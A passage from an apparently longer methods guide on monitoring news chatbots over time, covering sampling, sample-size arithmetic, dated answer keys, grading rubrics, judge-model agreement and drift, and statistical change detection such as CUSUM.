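A chatbot may retrieve different pages for users in different places. Sending every question from one place keeps the rounds comparable, but the answers then represent only what users there would see. If a monitor moves its server from Manila to Oslo, the ferry answers may start citing Norwegian newspapers, while the answers to the arithmetic controls stay the same. Wang and colleagues sent every request from one network. Encarnación and colleagues spread their traffic across rotating proxies, which are relay servers that change the apparent internet address. Proxies in several countries could raise the noise floor, because each repeat of a question might bring up pages local to a different country.

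The monitor should keep a separate series for each language. Nguyen and colleagues asked three of their questions in seven languages, and ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana. It gave no sources in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese ones. An average over all seven languages would hide these differences, and would rise if the monitor just added English questions. The language settings of the browser and account should match the question. A mismatch is hard to spot afterwards because chatbots often cite English pages for questions in other languages. Even for Spanish, only 46.2% of citations clearly led to Spanish-language or national sites.

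The time of day matters because the news changes throughout the day. If a monitor questions one chatbot hours after another, the later one may appear better informed only because more has been reported. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper on Stanford's test with BBC reports, describes running the models in parallel each day, which avoids this problem. Asking at a fixed hour makes days comparable but doesn't show how chatbots answer at other hours, and a breaking story needs hourly sampling. The hour should be set in universal time, because local clocks change twice a year in many countries. If a monitor asks too early, many of the answers it marks wrong will match that morning's reports.

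Asking more often makes it easier to date a change. If a chatbot refuses a topic for five days and then answers again, a monthly monitor will probably miss the refusals or record one unexplained odd result. Metaxa and Engler describe a rise in refusals that had disappeared a week later. Asking daily costs more unless the monitor collects fewer answers each time. With a budget of 700 answers a week, a monitor could collect 100 a day and combine them for weekly comparisons. The daily scores would fluctuate, but the monitor could still date a large change to within a day or two.

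### How many repeats

*Stochastic lies* (Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues, 2024), an audit of chatbot answers about the war in Ukraine, shows how misleading a single answer can be. In October 2023, the researchers tested Perplexity, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat on 28 prompts related to Russian disinformation, such as who was responsible for shooting down flight MH17. Four people typed every prompt into every chatbot at around the same time, starting a new chat for each prompt and using the same university network to limit the effects of location and earlier conversations. The researchers graded the 336 answers by whether they matched, partly matched or contradicted an answer that experts had agreed on, or gave no response.

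Bard matched the experts fully in 73% of its answers, Perplexity in 64% and Bing Chat in 56%, but there were large differences between people who had asked the same thing. For two of the four people using Bing Chat, the grades differed on 53% of the prompts. When asked whether Ukraine had committed genocide in Donbas, Bard told one person that it had not and another that this was a realistic possibility. For two of the people using Perplexity, the grades differed on only 3% of the prompts. Comparing only those two sets would have made the chatbot look almost perfectly stable, but other pairs of Perplexity sets differed more.

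Some of the differences may come from the grading, since the two graders agreed well but not perfectly on accuracy. The products have also changed. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that two app answers to the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. But their questions were mostly multiple choice, with search off, and open questions about a war leave more room for variation.

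Metaxa and Engler base their advice of 15 to 25 repeats on preliminary research, but the arithmetic supports a number in that range for tracking one question. If a chatbot repeats a rumour in 10% of its answers, four repeats will miss it 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and twenty will miss it 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If it refuses a question half the time, the standard error of the measured refusal rate is 25 percentage points with four repeats and 11 with twenty. The repeats should be sent within a few minutes of each other, because spreading them over a day would mix random variation with real changes in the news.

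### How many questions

Measuring accuracy over a whole period is a different problem. To tell whether accuracy has changed from p₁ to p₂, a monitor needs this many independent answers in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 answers per period. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% takes only about 200. Many monitors collect too few answers to detect a five-point change reliably.

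Repeating the same questions in both periods reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions to detect a small difference, equivalent to 90% versus about 83%. With different questions in each period, the formula gives about 390 per period, but half as many are enough if the same questions are repeated and the two answers to each have a correlation of 0.5.

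Within a period, correlation has the opposite effect. Suppose a monitor asks 30 questions, three about each of ten stories. If the chatbot finds a bad article about the ferry, it may get all three ferry questions wrong, so they do not count as three independent tests. The effective number of answers is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of answers, m is the number of questions per story, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same story. With ρ = 0.5, the 30 questions are equivalent to 30 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 15 independent answers. To get the equivalent of 680 independent answers, the monitor would need 1,360 questions.

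Repeats of one question also form a group, and a tightly correlated one. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its repeats agree 94.8% of the time, as in Wang and colleagues' app tests. The correlation between repeats is then about 0.71. A monitor can spend 2,000 answers in several ways:

| Questions | Repeats of each | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | about 138 |
| 400 | 5 | about 520 |
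| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

Adding questions improves an estimate of accuracy on the news in general much more than adding repeats. Twenty repeats make sense for a few questions whose answers researchers want to follow closely. Researchers should not treat 2,000 answers to 100 questions as 2,000 separate tests. Pu and colleagues avoided this by averaging the three answers to each question before comparing the app with the API.

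### What to store

A score can't be checked or corrected later without the answer behind it. If researchers discover in May that the official death toll for March was wrong, they will have to grade the March answers again. They may also want to look for something that nobody thought of at the time, such as how often the chatbot warned that the toll might rise. A monitor should keep at least the following:

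| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact question and any instructions sent with it | Repeating the test and finding accidental changes in wording |
| Full answer, with a screenshot if it came from an app | Grading again and checking what users saw |
| Model name requested and model name returned | Dating replacements |
| Time sent and time received, in universal time | Comparing the answer with what was known at that moment |
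| Account type, memory, search, location, language and other settings | Ruling out changes in the set-up |
| Search queries and the pages they returned, where visible | Separating poor searching from poor reading |
| Cited links and where each appears in the answer | Checking whether a source supports the sentence beside it |
| Archived copies of the cited pages | Checking sources that have since changed |
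| Refusals, errors and blank answers | Distinguishing a silent chatbot from a failed collection |

A copied answer can be incomplete. Pu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's copy button left out a short introduction that GPT-5.4 displayed above its final answer, so they selected the text by hand. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, saved screenshots, the page as users saw it, and the network traffic between the browser and the chatbot company. The traffic included search activity and full link addresses that the page did not show.

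Researchers get only part of the retrieval record, and which part depends on the chatbot. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports that ChatGPT's API returned both the pages found by the search and the ones cited, while Gemini's returned only the sources used in the answer. A comparison of "pages retrieved" would therefore undercount Gemini's. The same audit recorded a zero when the data showed that an answer had no sources, and a missing value when the data didn't show whether it had any. If a monitor records zero in both cases, a failure in the collection software will look like a chatbot that has stopped citing its sources.

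The monitor should save its own copies of the cited pages within minutes, before news sites rewrite them, although copyright may prevent it from publishing the copies.

A monitor also needs a log of every change to its own set-up, including new questions, software updates, replaced accounts, moved servers, different graders and failed rounds. Omena's *Longitudinal Prompt Methods* gives a small example from a project on ChatGPT's search between December 2024 and June 2025. The project began with one prompt and logged the date of each follow-up question it added, such as one on 11 February 2025 about how ChatGPT selects its web sources. With those dates, a reader can check whether a shift in the answers coincides with a longer sequence of prompts. For larger changes, a monitor should run the old and new set-ups side by side for a few rounds to measure the difference.

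### Terms of service and legal access

Companies sell API access for automated use, but their terms for consumer apps may forbid automation. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict software that operates a browser, even for research, and that other researchers could face legal or practical barriers to repeating the audit. To limit the load on the companies, they sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a limit. At that rate, asking 100 questions 20 times each would take 40 hours, too long to do daily. Typing the questions by hand, as Makhortykh and colleagues did, avoids the restriction on automation but takes far more work. The series may also have a gap if a company blocks the accounts used to collect answers.

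Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may take legal action to discourage research in the public interest, as some social media companies have done. They want legislators to create a safe harbour (legal protection) for people who audit or monitor language models, and they urge universities to be ready to defend their researchers. Researchers who plan to monitor chatbots for several years should get legal advice and an institution's backing before they start.

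Researchers in the European Union may soon be able to request data from OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission considers ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which qualifies because it can respond to queries by searching the web, among other things. The designation requires OpenAI to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, a law firm's note, gives the compliance deadline as January 2027, so as of December 2026 researchers cannot yet rely on these duties.

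The scope of the duties is also uncertain. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users. They expect many questions about the designation, including what happens with answers ChatGPT writes without searching, to be settled only as the Commission begins to supervise the service.

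The Act lets approved researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The most useful records for a news monitor would be the dates of model changes and figures on how people phrase their questions, neither of which outsiders can observe. But access to this data does not give monitors permission to automate the app, and they will still have to collect their own answers.

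## Grading answers when the facts are still changing

An answer about a developing story can match every reliable report at 11 a.m. and be false by 1 p.m. A monitor therefore needs a dated answer key that records what each reliable source was reporting at each moment. Graders mark each answer twice, once against the reports available when the chatbot gave it and once against what later proved true. The first grading has a precedent at PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site that bases its rulings on the information available when a person made a statement.

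### One death toll, three figures

The Glória funicular in Lisbon derailed at about 6 p.m. on 3 September 2025. Early reports put the death toll at 15. The next morning the head of the city's civil protection agency raised the toll, as MIA's *Death toll in Lisbon funicular derailment rises to at least 17* (2025) reported. The agency then found a duplicate record. One injured person had died in hospital overnight, not two, so the toll was 16. The Portugal News' *Lisbon death toll corrected to 16* (2025) reported the correction at 12:42 p.m.

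Suppose a monitor had asked several chatbots how many people had died so far:

| Time asked | Answer | Against reports at the time | Against what proved true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 10 p.m. | 15 | Right | Right |
| 4 September, 11 a.m. | 17 | Right | Wrong |
| 4 September, 11 a.m. | 16 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 September, 11 a.m. | 15 | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 September, 3 p.m. | 17 | Wrong | Wrong |
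| 4 September, 3 p.m. | 16 | Right | Right |

Each column has three right answers, so publishing only the totals would hide the disagreement between the gradings. The first grading measures how well a chatbot finds and passes on the available reporting, and the second measures whether its users ended up with the truth. On the morning of 4 September, a chatbot that passed on the available reporting perfectly would have failed the second grading, while one that answered 16 would have passed it through luck or an arithmetic mistake. If every chatbot's second score drops on the same day while the first holds steady, errors in the reporting are probably the cause.

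Graders also need dates for the second grading. The final toll was 16, but the sixteenth victim died overnight, so 15 was the correct figure at 10 p.m. Graders who used the final toll for every answer would mark a 10 p.m. answer of 15 as wrong.

Wording also affects whether an answer stays true. "Officials said this morning that 17 people had died" was still true after the toll was corrected downward, but "17 people died" was not. "At least 17" was also wrong, because it allows only for a rise. A monitor should decide in advance how to treat such phrases, and the simplest way is to record the number and its attribution separately.

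Reliable sources don't all correct a figure at the same time. Associated Press' *Portugal observes national day of mourning* (2025), on the website of an Oregon broadcaster, still gave 17 and was time-stamped 2:02 p.m., more than an hour after the correction even if the time stamp was in Lisbon time. A chatbot searching that afternoon could have found two reputable reports that disagreed. In this case the agency had withdrawn its own figure, so 16 should replace 17 in the answer key. The monitor might still accept 17 for another hour or two, and after that mark it as outdated rather than invented.

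Someone has to write the answer key while the story develops, because news sites rewrite their pages. ECO News' *Death toll rises to 16 in Glória Elevator derailment* (2025) bears the date of the crash but gives a death toll announced the next day. Anyone rebuilding the key from that page would wrongly conclude that the toll of 16 was known on the first evening. The website NewsSniffer stores successive versions of some articles, including a Guardian article whose paragraph on the toll changed as the count did. Such archives can fill gaps in a key, but only for the outlets they cover.

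### What to measure

Accuracy is only one of the things that can change. A monitor should keep a separate series for each of these:

| Measure | What to count |
|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Answers whose central facts match the key, under each grading |
| Non-response | Answers that decline the question or give no usable information |
| Stated uncertainty | Provisional facts presented as settled, and settled facts presented as doubtful |
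| False premises | Answers that challenge an untrue assumption, and answers that supply the right fact |
| Citation support | Claims that the cited page contains |
| Outlets cited | How many, which ones, and how unevenly |

Non-responses should be tracked separately over time because a single accuracy figure treats a refusal like a false answer. Suppose one chatbot gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, while another gives 70 right and 10 wrong and declines 20 times. Both score 70%, but the first gives three times as many wrong answers. If a company makes its chatbot more cautious, the shares of right and wrong answers may both fall, which only separate counts will show.

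When grading accuracy, it helps to distinguish outdated facts from invented ones. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes a May 2025 answer in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died and the page it cited gave his successor's name. A grader who looked only at the link would have approved the answer.

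Under the toolkit, chatbots should also convey as much certainty as a statement warrants. To measure this, graders need the answer key to show whether each fact was settled, provisional or disputed when the chatbot answered. If graders only counted hedges, they would reward a chatbot that adds "reports may change" to every answer, even for settled facts such as the year of the moon landing.

Challenging a false premise and supplying the right fact are partly separate skills. Stanford's test with BBC reports included misleading questions made by altering details of real events. The chatbot that noticed the most false premises (80%) came second in giving correct answers. The chatbot that gave the most correct answers noticed 59%, and *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* attributes its success to strong retrieval. A monitor that merged the two skills into one score could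 miss a chatbot getting better at one and worse at the other.

### Debunk, muddled or fail

Many answers to questions about false claims are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* offers a workable rule for them. In July 2026 the American public radio network and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, each with a neutral question and a leading one. NPR then asked three things about each answer:

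1. Did it begin with a direct and accurate yes or no, or, for a leading question, by challenging the premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or its sourcing at any point?
3. Did it reach the correct conclusion?

NPR graded an answer as a debunk if it got three yeses, a complete fail if it got three noes, and "muddled" if it got a mixture. It judged the gist and the central facts and did not check every sentence. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories.

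One borderline answer came from Meta AI. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and described the supposed report. *Le Point* had published no such story, but pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video impersonating the magazine. In the sixth paragraph of its answer, Meta AI said it could find no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian governments, and it repeated this caution at the end.

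NPR did not count answers of this kind as debunks. Under the rule, the first question gets a no, because the answer opened by presenting the story as real reporting. The second arguably gets a yes, because the answer correctly cautioned that confirmation was missing, although it was wrong about the source itself. The third is doubtful, because "unconfirmed" is weaker than "false". "Muddled" seems the right code, but two careful graders could reach it through different answers to the questions.

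NPR counted both muddled answers and complete fails as failures. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. Merging the two codes is defensible in a one-off audit of how often users get a clear correction. But it can hide changes over time, because a chatbot that moved from complete fails to late caveats would show no improvement. A monitor should keep the three yes-or-no answers for every response so it can apply either definition later.

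### Comparing the sources

The number of links in an answer is a poor measure of its quality. In the Stanford test, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often of the six chatbots but was the third most accurate, while GPT-5 cited them in 97.8% of its responses and ranked fifth in accuracy. Graders have to open the links and check each claim. NPR reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis did this for Google's AI Overviews and found that the cited sources didn't support about one claim in nine. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

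Software can do only part of this work. In Santa Clara University's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale*, just 2 of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 80% accuracy at listing the statements that a news story attributes to a source. Those are older models, so current ones may well do better.

Outlets are easier to track, because software can read them from the web addresses. To compare two rounds, a monitor can divide the number of outlets cited in both by the number cited in either. This is the Jaccard similarity:

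J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a chatbot cites five outlets in March and five in April, and three are the same, it has cited seven in all and the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The same formula works for individual pages, but news sites publish new articles every day, so the overlap in pages will fall between rounds even if the chatbot keeps citing the same outlets.

An overlap of 0.43 has to be compared with the overlap found when the same request is repeated. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) repeated requests to GPT-4o mini ten times on each of ten topics and found a median overlap of 0.8 in the cited pages. By that standard, 0.43 would be a large change. But GPT-5.4's answers overlapped far less in Pu and colleagues' health test, so each chatbot and type of question needs its own baseline.

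For the main part of that 2025 audit, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through their APIs, for the ten latest news articles on each of 24 topics, such as the Gaza war and US tariffs. They did this every evening at 8 p.m. from 15 to 21 May 2025. They also ran the same topics through Google News, collecting 504 answers and 168 pages of Google results in total. Google News showed an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini, 13.1 for Claude and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini. The difference between Gemini and Google News was not statistically significant.

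They also measured how unevenly each system spread its links, using the Gini index, which economists use for income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here n is the number of outlets, xᵢ is how often outlet i appears, and x̄ is the average. If four outlets appear five times each, G is 0. If one appears 17 times and the other three once each, G is 96/160, or 0.6. Only GPT-4o mini was significantly more uneven than Google News. The index leaves out outlets that never appear, so a chatbot that cited only two newspapers, equally often, would score 0. A monitor should always report the index with the number of outlets.

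The reliability results depended on who had rated the outlets. According to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores news sources, GPT-4o mini chose more factual outlets than Google News, Claude chose slightly less factual ones, and Gemini did not differ significantly. According to Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources, all three models chose more reliable outlets than Google News. Anyone tracking reliability should therefore choose a list at the start and keep a dated copy, since a changed rating would otherwise look like a change in the chatbot.

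GPT-4o mini also ranked 68 outlets that have agreements with OpenAI higher than the other systems did, and gave them a larger share of its links. OpenAI may favour its partners, or other publishers may have blocked its crawler, and link counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. The audit also doesn't show what readers of the apps saw, because its prompts asked for only a list of articles and few people ask for news that way. A week is too short to reveal much change, but the audit is easy to repeat, and the same counts taken every month would show when a chatbot began to rely on fewer outlets.

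### Journalists and judge models

People can apply all these measures, but slowly. For the study behind the toolkit, 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers. At ten minutes per answer, one round would take more than 500 hours. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) priced one call to a strong judge model (a language model that grades other models' answers) at $0.00156, so 3,000 grades would cost less than $5. Li assumed short texts of about 600 tokens (word fragments), but even at ten times the price, a monitor could afford to grade every answer every day.

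Whether the cheap grades are good enough depends on how well they match those of people. Simple percentages mislead when most answers fall into one category. Suppose a journalist and a judge model both grade 100 answers:

| | Judge: right | Judge: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist: right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Journalist: wrong | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 answers, which sounds impressive, but the judge caught only half of the errors that the journalist found. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

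κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same totals but assigned grades at random, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. A judge that marked every answer correct would also agree with the journalist 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0. *LAMUS* (2026) sets out the conventional scale, on which 0.41–0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61–0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect.

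Kappa can mislead in the other direction, by making high agreement look low. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists agreed 84.7% of the time on whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct, yet kappa was only 0.12 because they marked nearly all the points correct. Publishing the four counts from the table solves the problem, since readers can calculate any statistic from them.

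On well-defined tasks, judge models agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI, the rates were 86.7% (kappa 0.71) and 88.9% (kappa 0.76). But an average can hide low agreement on some measures. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports kappas from 0.34 to 0.97, depending on the criterion, for a set of judges grading responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. A news monitor should likewise report agreement for each measure, because checking a death toll is much easier than deciding whether an answer was too confident.

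On news questions, AI judges agreed more often about whether an answer was correct than about why it was wrong. When Stanford's researchers had three judge models grade 850 free-text answers against a key, all three agreed on 94.7% of them, and the overall score ranged from 70.2% to 71.1% depending on the judge. When three models sorted wrong answers by cause, they were unanimous only 54.5% of the time.

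However, judge models can agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search results for Brazilian official documents, kappas were 0.63 to 0.91 between judge models but only 0.32 to 0.53 between judges and people. The judges all tended to score too generously. Asking one judge several times doesn't help much either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took the majority vote from five runs of a small model, which raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2% because the model kept making the same mistakes.

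Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the largest use of judges on news so far. The company tuned its judges until they agreed with a panel of experts, including journalists, 86% of the time, then used them to grade 12,542 answers from four chatbots. The judges found a factual error in about 30% of the answers. If the 86% agreement held for accuracy alone, and the experts found errors equally often, kappa would be a respectable 0.67 or so. The judges would still disagree with the experts on one answer in seven, a larger share than most changes that monitoring is meant to detect. If these errors stay constant over time, they distort the trend only to a limited extent.

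Judges also have biases that matter for news. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier findings that judges favour long answers, answers from related models, and answers without expressions of doubt. The last bias could penalise a chatbot for being properly cautious about an early death toll. Judges that choose the better of two answers are also sensitive to the order in which the answers appear. Yang and colleagues found that one of the stronger models they tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the answers. Grading each answer alone against the key avoids that problem.

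Lee and colleagues' experiment is directly relevant to dated answer keys. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference supplied. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the altered reference but contradicted what it had learned in training. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Stronger instructions reduced GPT-4o's errors but did not eliminate them. The effect was weaker for fast-changing facts, probably because the judges had learned less about them.

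A dated answer key contains entries now known to be false, such as 17 deaths in the Lisbon crash. A judge model trained before the crash won't have learned any other figure. One trained a year later may have learned that 16 people died, and could mark "17" wrong for the morning of 4 September despite the key. Monitors should test for this with a few old answers that match the key but are now known to be false.

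### When the judge changes

Companies update and retire judge models as well as chatbots, and a new judge can change the scores even when the chatbot stays the same. Suppose 85% of a chatbot's answers are right. The first judge passes 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, so the published score is 81.5%. Its replacement passes 98% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so the score rises to 86.3%. Readers would see an improvement of almost five points, although the chatbot's accuracy had not changed.

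*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three models graded the same research proposals, and found that newer judges are not reliably stricter. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma looked stricter on a specially built test set, but the difference mostly disappeared on ordinary proposals. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different, relevant justification for each, so reading a sample of the justifications would not have revealed the problem.

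The main remedy is a fixed set of answers that journalists have already graded. The current judge regrades them at regular intervals, and because the answers and the human grades never change, only a change in the judge can change the result. Li tested this on general chatbot answers and on summaries. When a newer, cheaper Gemini model secretly replaced the original judge, the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. The choice of statistical method matters a lot, because the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new score raised false alarms in 75% of the series in which nothing had changed.

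The frozen set also allows a correction. If s is the share of right answers that a judge passes, f the share of wrong answers it passes, and m the score it produces, the true accuracy is

p = (m − f) / (s − f)

For the lenient judge above, this gives (0.863 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or 85%, and the stricter judge's figures give the same result. Both s and f are estimates. If only 30 of 200 frozen answers are wrong, f has a standard error of about seven points, so a monitor should include extra wrong answers. These should be real, given Zhang and Yang's experience with Gemma, and about news, because the Mistral judge that failed on research proposals still worked on computer code.

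Zhang and Yang propose collecting about 200 trial grades from a new judge before it replaces the old one. If the new judge gives nearly every answer the same score, the monitor should not use it. If it ranks the answers in a different order than the old judge did, no formula can convert the old scores, and the monitor must grade the old answers again. If it is only stricter or more lenient throughout, a correction is enough.

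Regrading the old answers with the new judge is the safest course for a news monitor, because it costs little and means that one judge has graded the whole series. The monitor needs the stored answers and the dated key to do this, and it should publish the old series alongside the new one so that readers can see how much changing the judge affected the scores. If the two judges disagree about an early-morning death toll, someone should check whether the new judge's grade was based on the key or on its training data.

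A frozen set eventually stops resembling the answers that come in, so journalists need to grade some new answers too. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people simply because the cases change, as might happen when a monitor moves from election stories to a war. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a system that explains recommendations to viewers, where people regrade about 300 items a week. The judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, but the reviewers still found recurring faults that the agreement figures had not shown. With a sample of 300, an agreement rate of 90% has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. Grading that many answers every week would take 50 hours a week at ten minutes each, so a small monitor might do it monthly and whenever the judge changes.

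## Detecting that the answers have changed

A rise in a chatbot's error rate from 12% to 14% means little until the monitor has measured its noise floor.

### Measuring the noise floor

Researchers can measure part of the noise floor by repeating each question within a few minutes and counting how often the grades differ. Scores usually vary more from day to day, because searches return different pages and many monitoring projects use different questions each day. Researchers therefore also need to calculate the standard deviation of daily scores over a quiet period, perhaps 30 days with no announced model change and no shift in the control questions.

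If a chatbot gives 625 independent answers a day and 12% are wrong on average, chance alone gives the daily error rate a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 625), or 1.3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 2 points, other causes contribute about 1.5 points, since variances add and 1.3² + 1.5² is roughly 2². Alarm thresholds based only on the 1.3 points would trigger far too many alarms.

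Identical requests often produce different answers even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so should give the same answer each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

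The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Other users' requests therefore change the last digits of the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer can be different.

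Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities in four open models. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between identical runs, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A one-word answer with a probability close to 1 should therefore be more stable than a three-paragraph answer about an accident inquiry.

Server software can remove this variation by always adding numbers in the same order. With that change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines' answers were identical. The change slowed the server by an average of 34% in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and only the server's operator can make it. Users can't always set the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't let them.

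Cen and colleagues found this noise during the 2024 election. They set the temperature to zero and used models without internet access, but the answers still varied irregularly from day to day, more for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku. They could not identify the source, though batching may account for some of it. A noise floor measured at temperature zero would underestimate the noise in consumer apps, which add random sampling and live searches.

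### Tracking a score

A control chart plots a score over time, with a line at its usual average and limits on either side, normally three standard deviations away. If the error rate averages 12% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the limits are 8.1% and 15.9%, and any day outside them raises an alarm. This works well for large, sudden changes. But if the error rate rises to 14%, each day has only about a 7% chance of exceeding 15.9%, so the alarm takes two weeks on average.

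Small changes show up sooner if the monitor adds up the daily excesses. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a way of doing this in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ − k)

Here x_t is today's error rate, μ is the usual average and k is an allowance that keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating. The sum starts at zero and cannot fall below it. A common choice for k is half a standard deviation, which is 0.65 points here, with an alarm when the sum exceeds five standard deviations, or 6.5. A day with 14% errors adds 14 − 12 − 0.65 = 1.35 to the sum. The table shows a steady rise to 14% and a more realistic series with the same average:

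| Day | Steady errors | Sum | Varying errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 1.35 | 13.1% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 14.0% | 2.70 | 15.2% | 3.00 |
| 3 | 14.0% | 4.05 | 14.4% | 4.75 |
| 4 | 14.0% | 5.40 | 12.3% | 4.40 |
| 5 | 14.0% | 6.75 | 15.0% | 6.75 |

Both series trigger the alarm on the fifth day, although no single day exceeds the control chart's limit of 15.9%. To detect improvements as well, the monitor needs a second sum for days below the average.

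The last day on which the sum stood at zero gives a rough date for the change. Researchers who already have the whole series can do better by trying every possible date τ and choosing the one that minimises

Σ_{t≤τ} (x_t − x̄₁)² + Σ_{t>τ} (x_t − x̄₂)²

where x̄₁ and x̄₂ are the averages before and after it. This is the simplest form of change-point detection. Some date will give the best split even when the series is pure noise, so the researchers should repeat the search on many copies of the series with the days shuffled. The change is credible if the split in the real series fits better than the best splits in nearly all the shuffled ones.

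These calculations assume that each day's noise is independent of the previous day's. That assumption fails for news, because one bad article can produce wrong answers all week. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends methods that allow today's result to depend on earlier ones. A simpler precaution is to test the alarm on a few quiet months of the monitor's own data and raise the threshold if the alarm goes off too often.

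Each measure needs its own sum. Suppose a chatbot goes from 83% right, 12% wrong and 5% non-responses to 78%, 12% and 10%. The sum for errors would miss this, and so would some commercial tools. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing brand recommendations, reports that the industry has settled on a measure called the Population Stability Index for comparing shares like these:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

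where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares. The result here is 0.04, and by the usual rule of thumb anything below 0.1 counts as stable. With 625 answers in each period, though, the rise in non-responses is more than three times its standard error. The rule of thumb takes no account of how many answers stand behind the shares.

### Tracking the text

Scores only cover what someone has decided to grade. To look for other changes, researchers can convert every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cen and colleagues used lists of 384 numbers. They averaged the embeddings of all the answers a model gave to one question during the study, and measured how far each day's answer was from that average:

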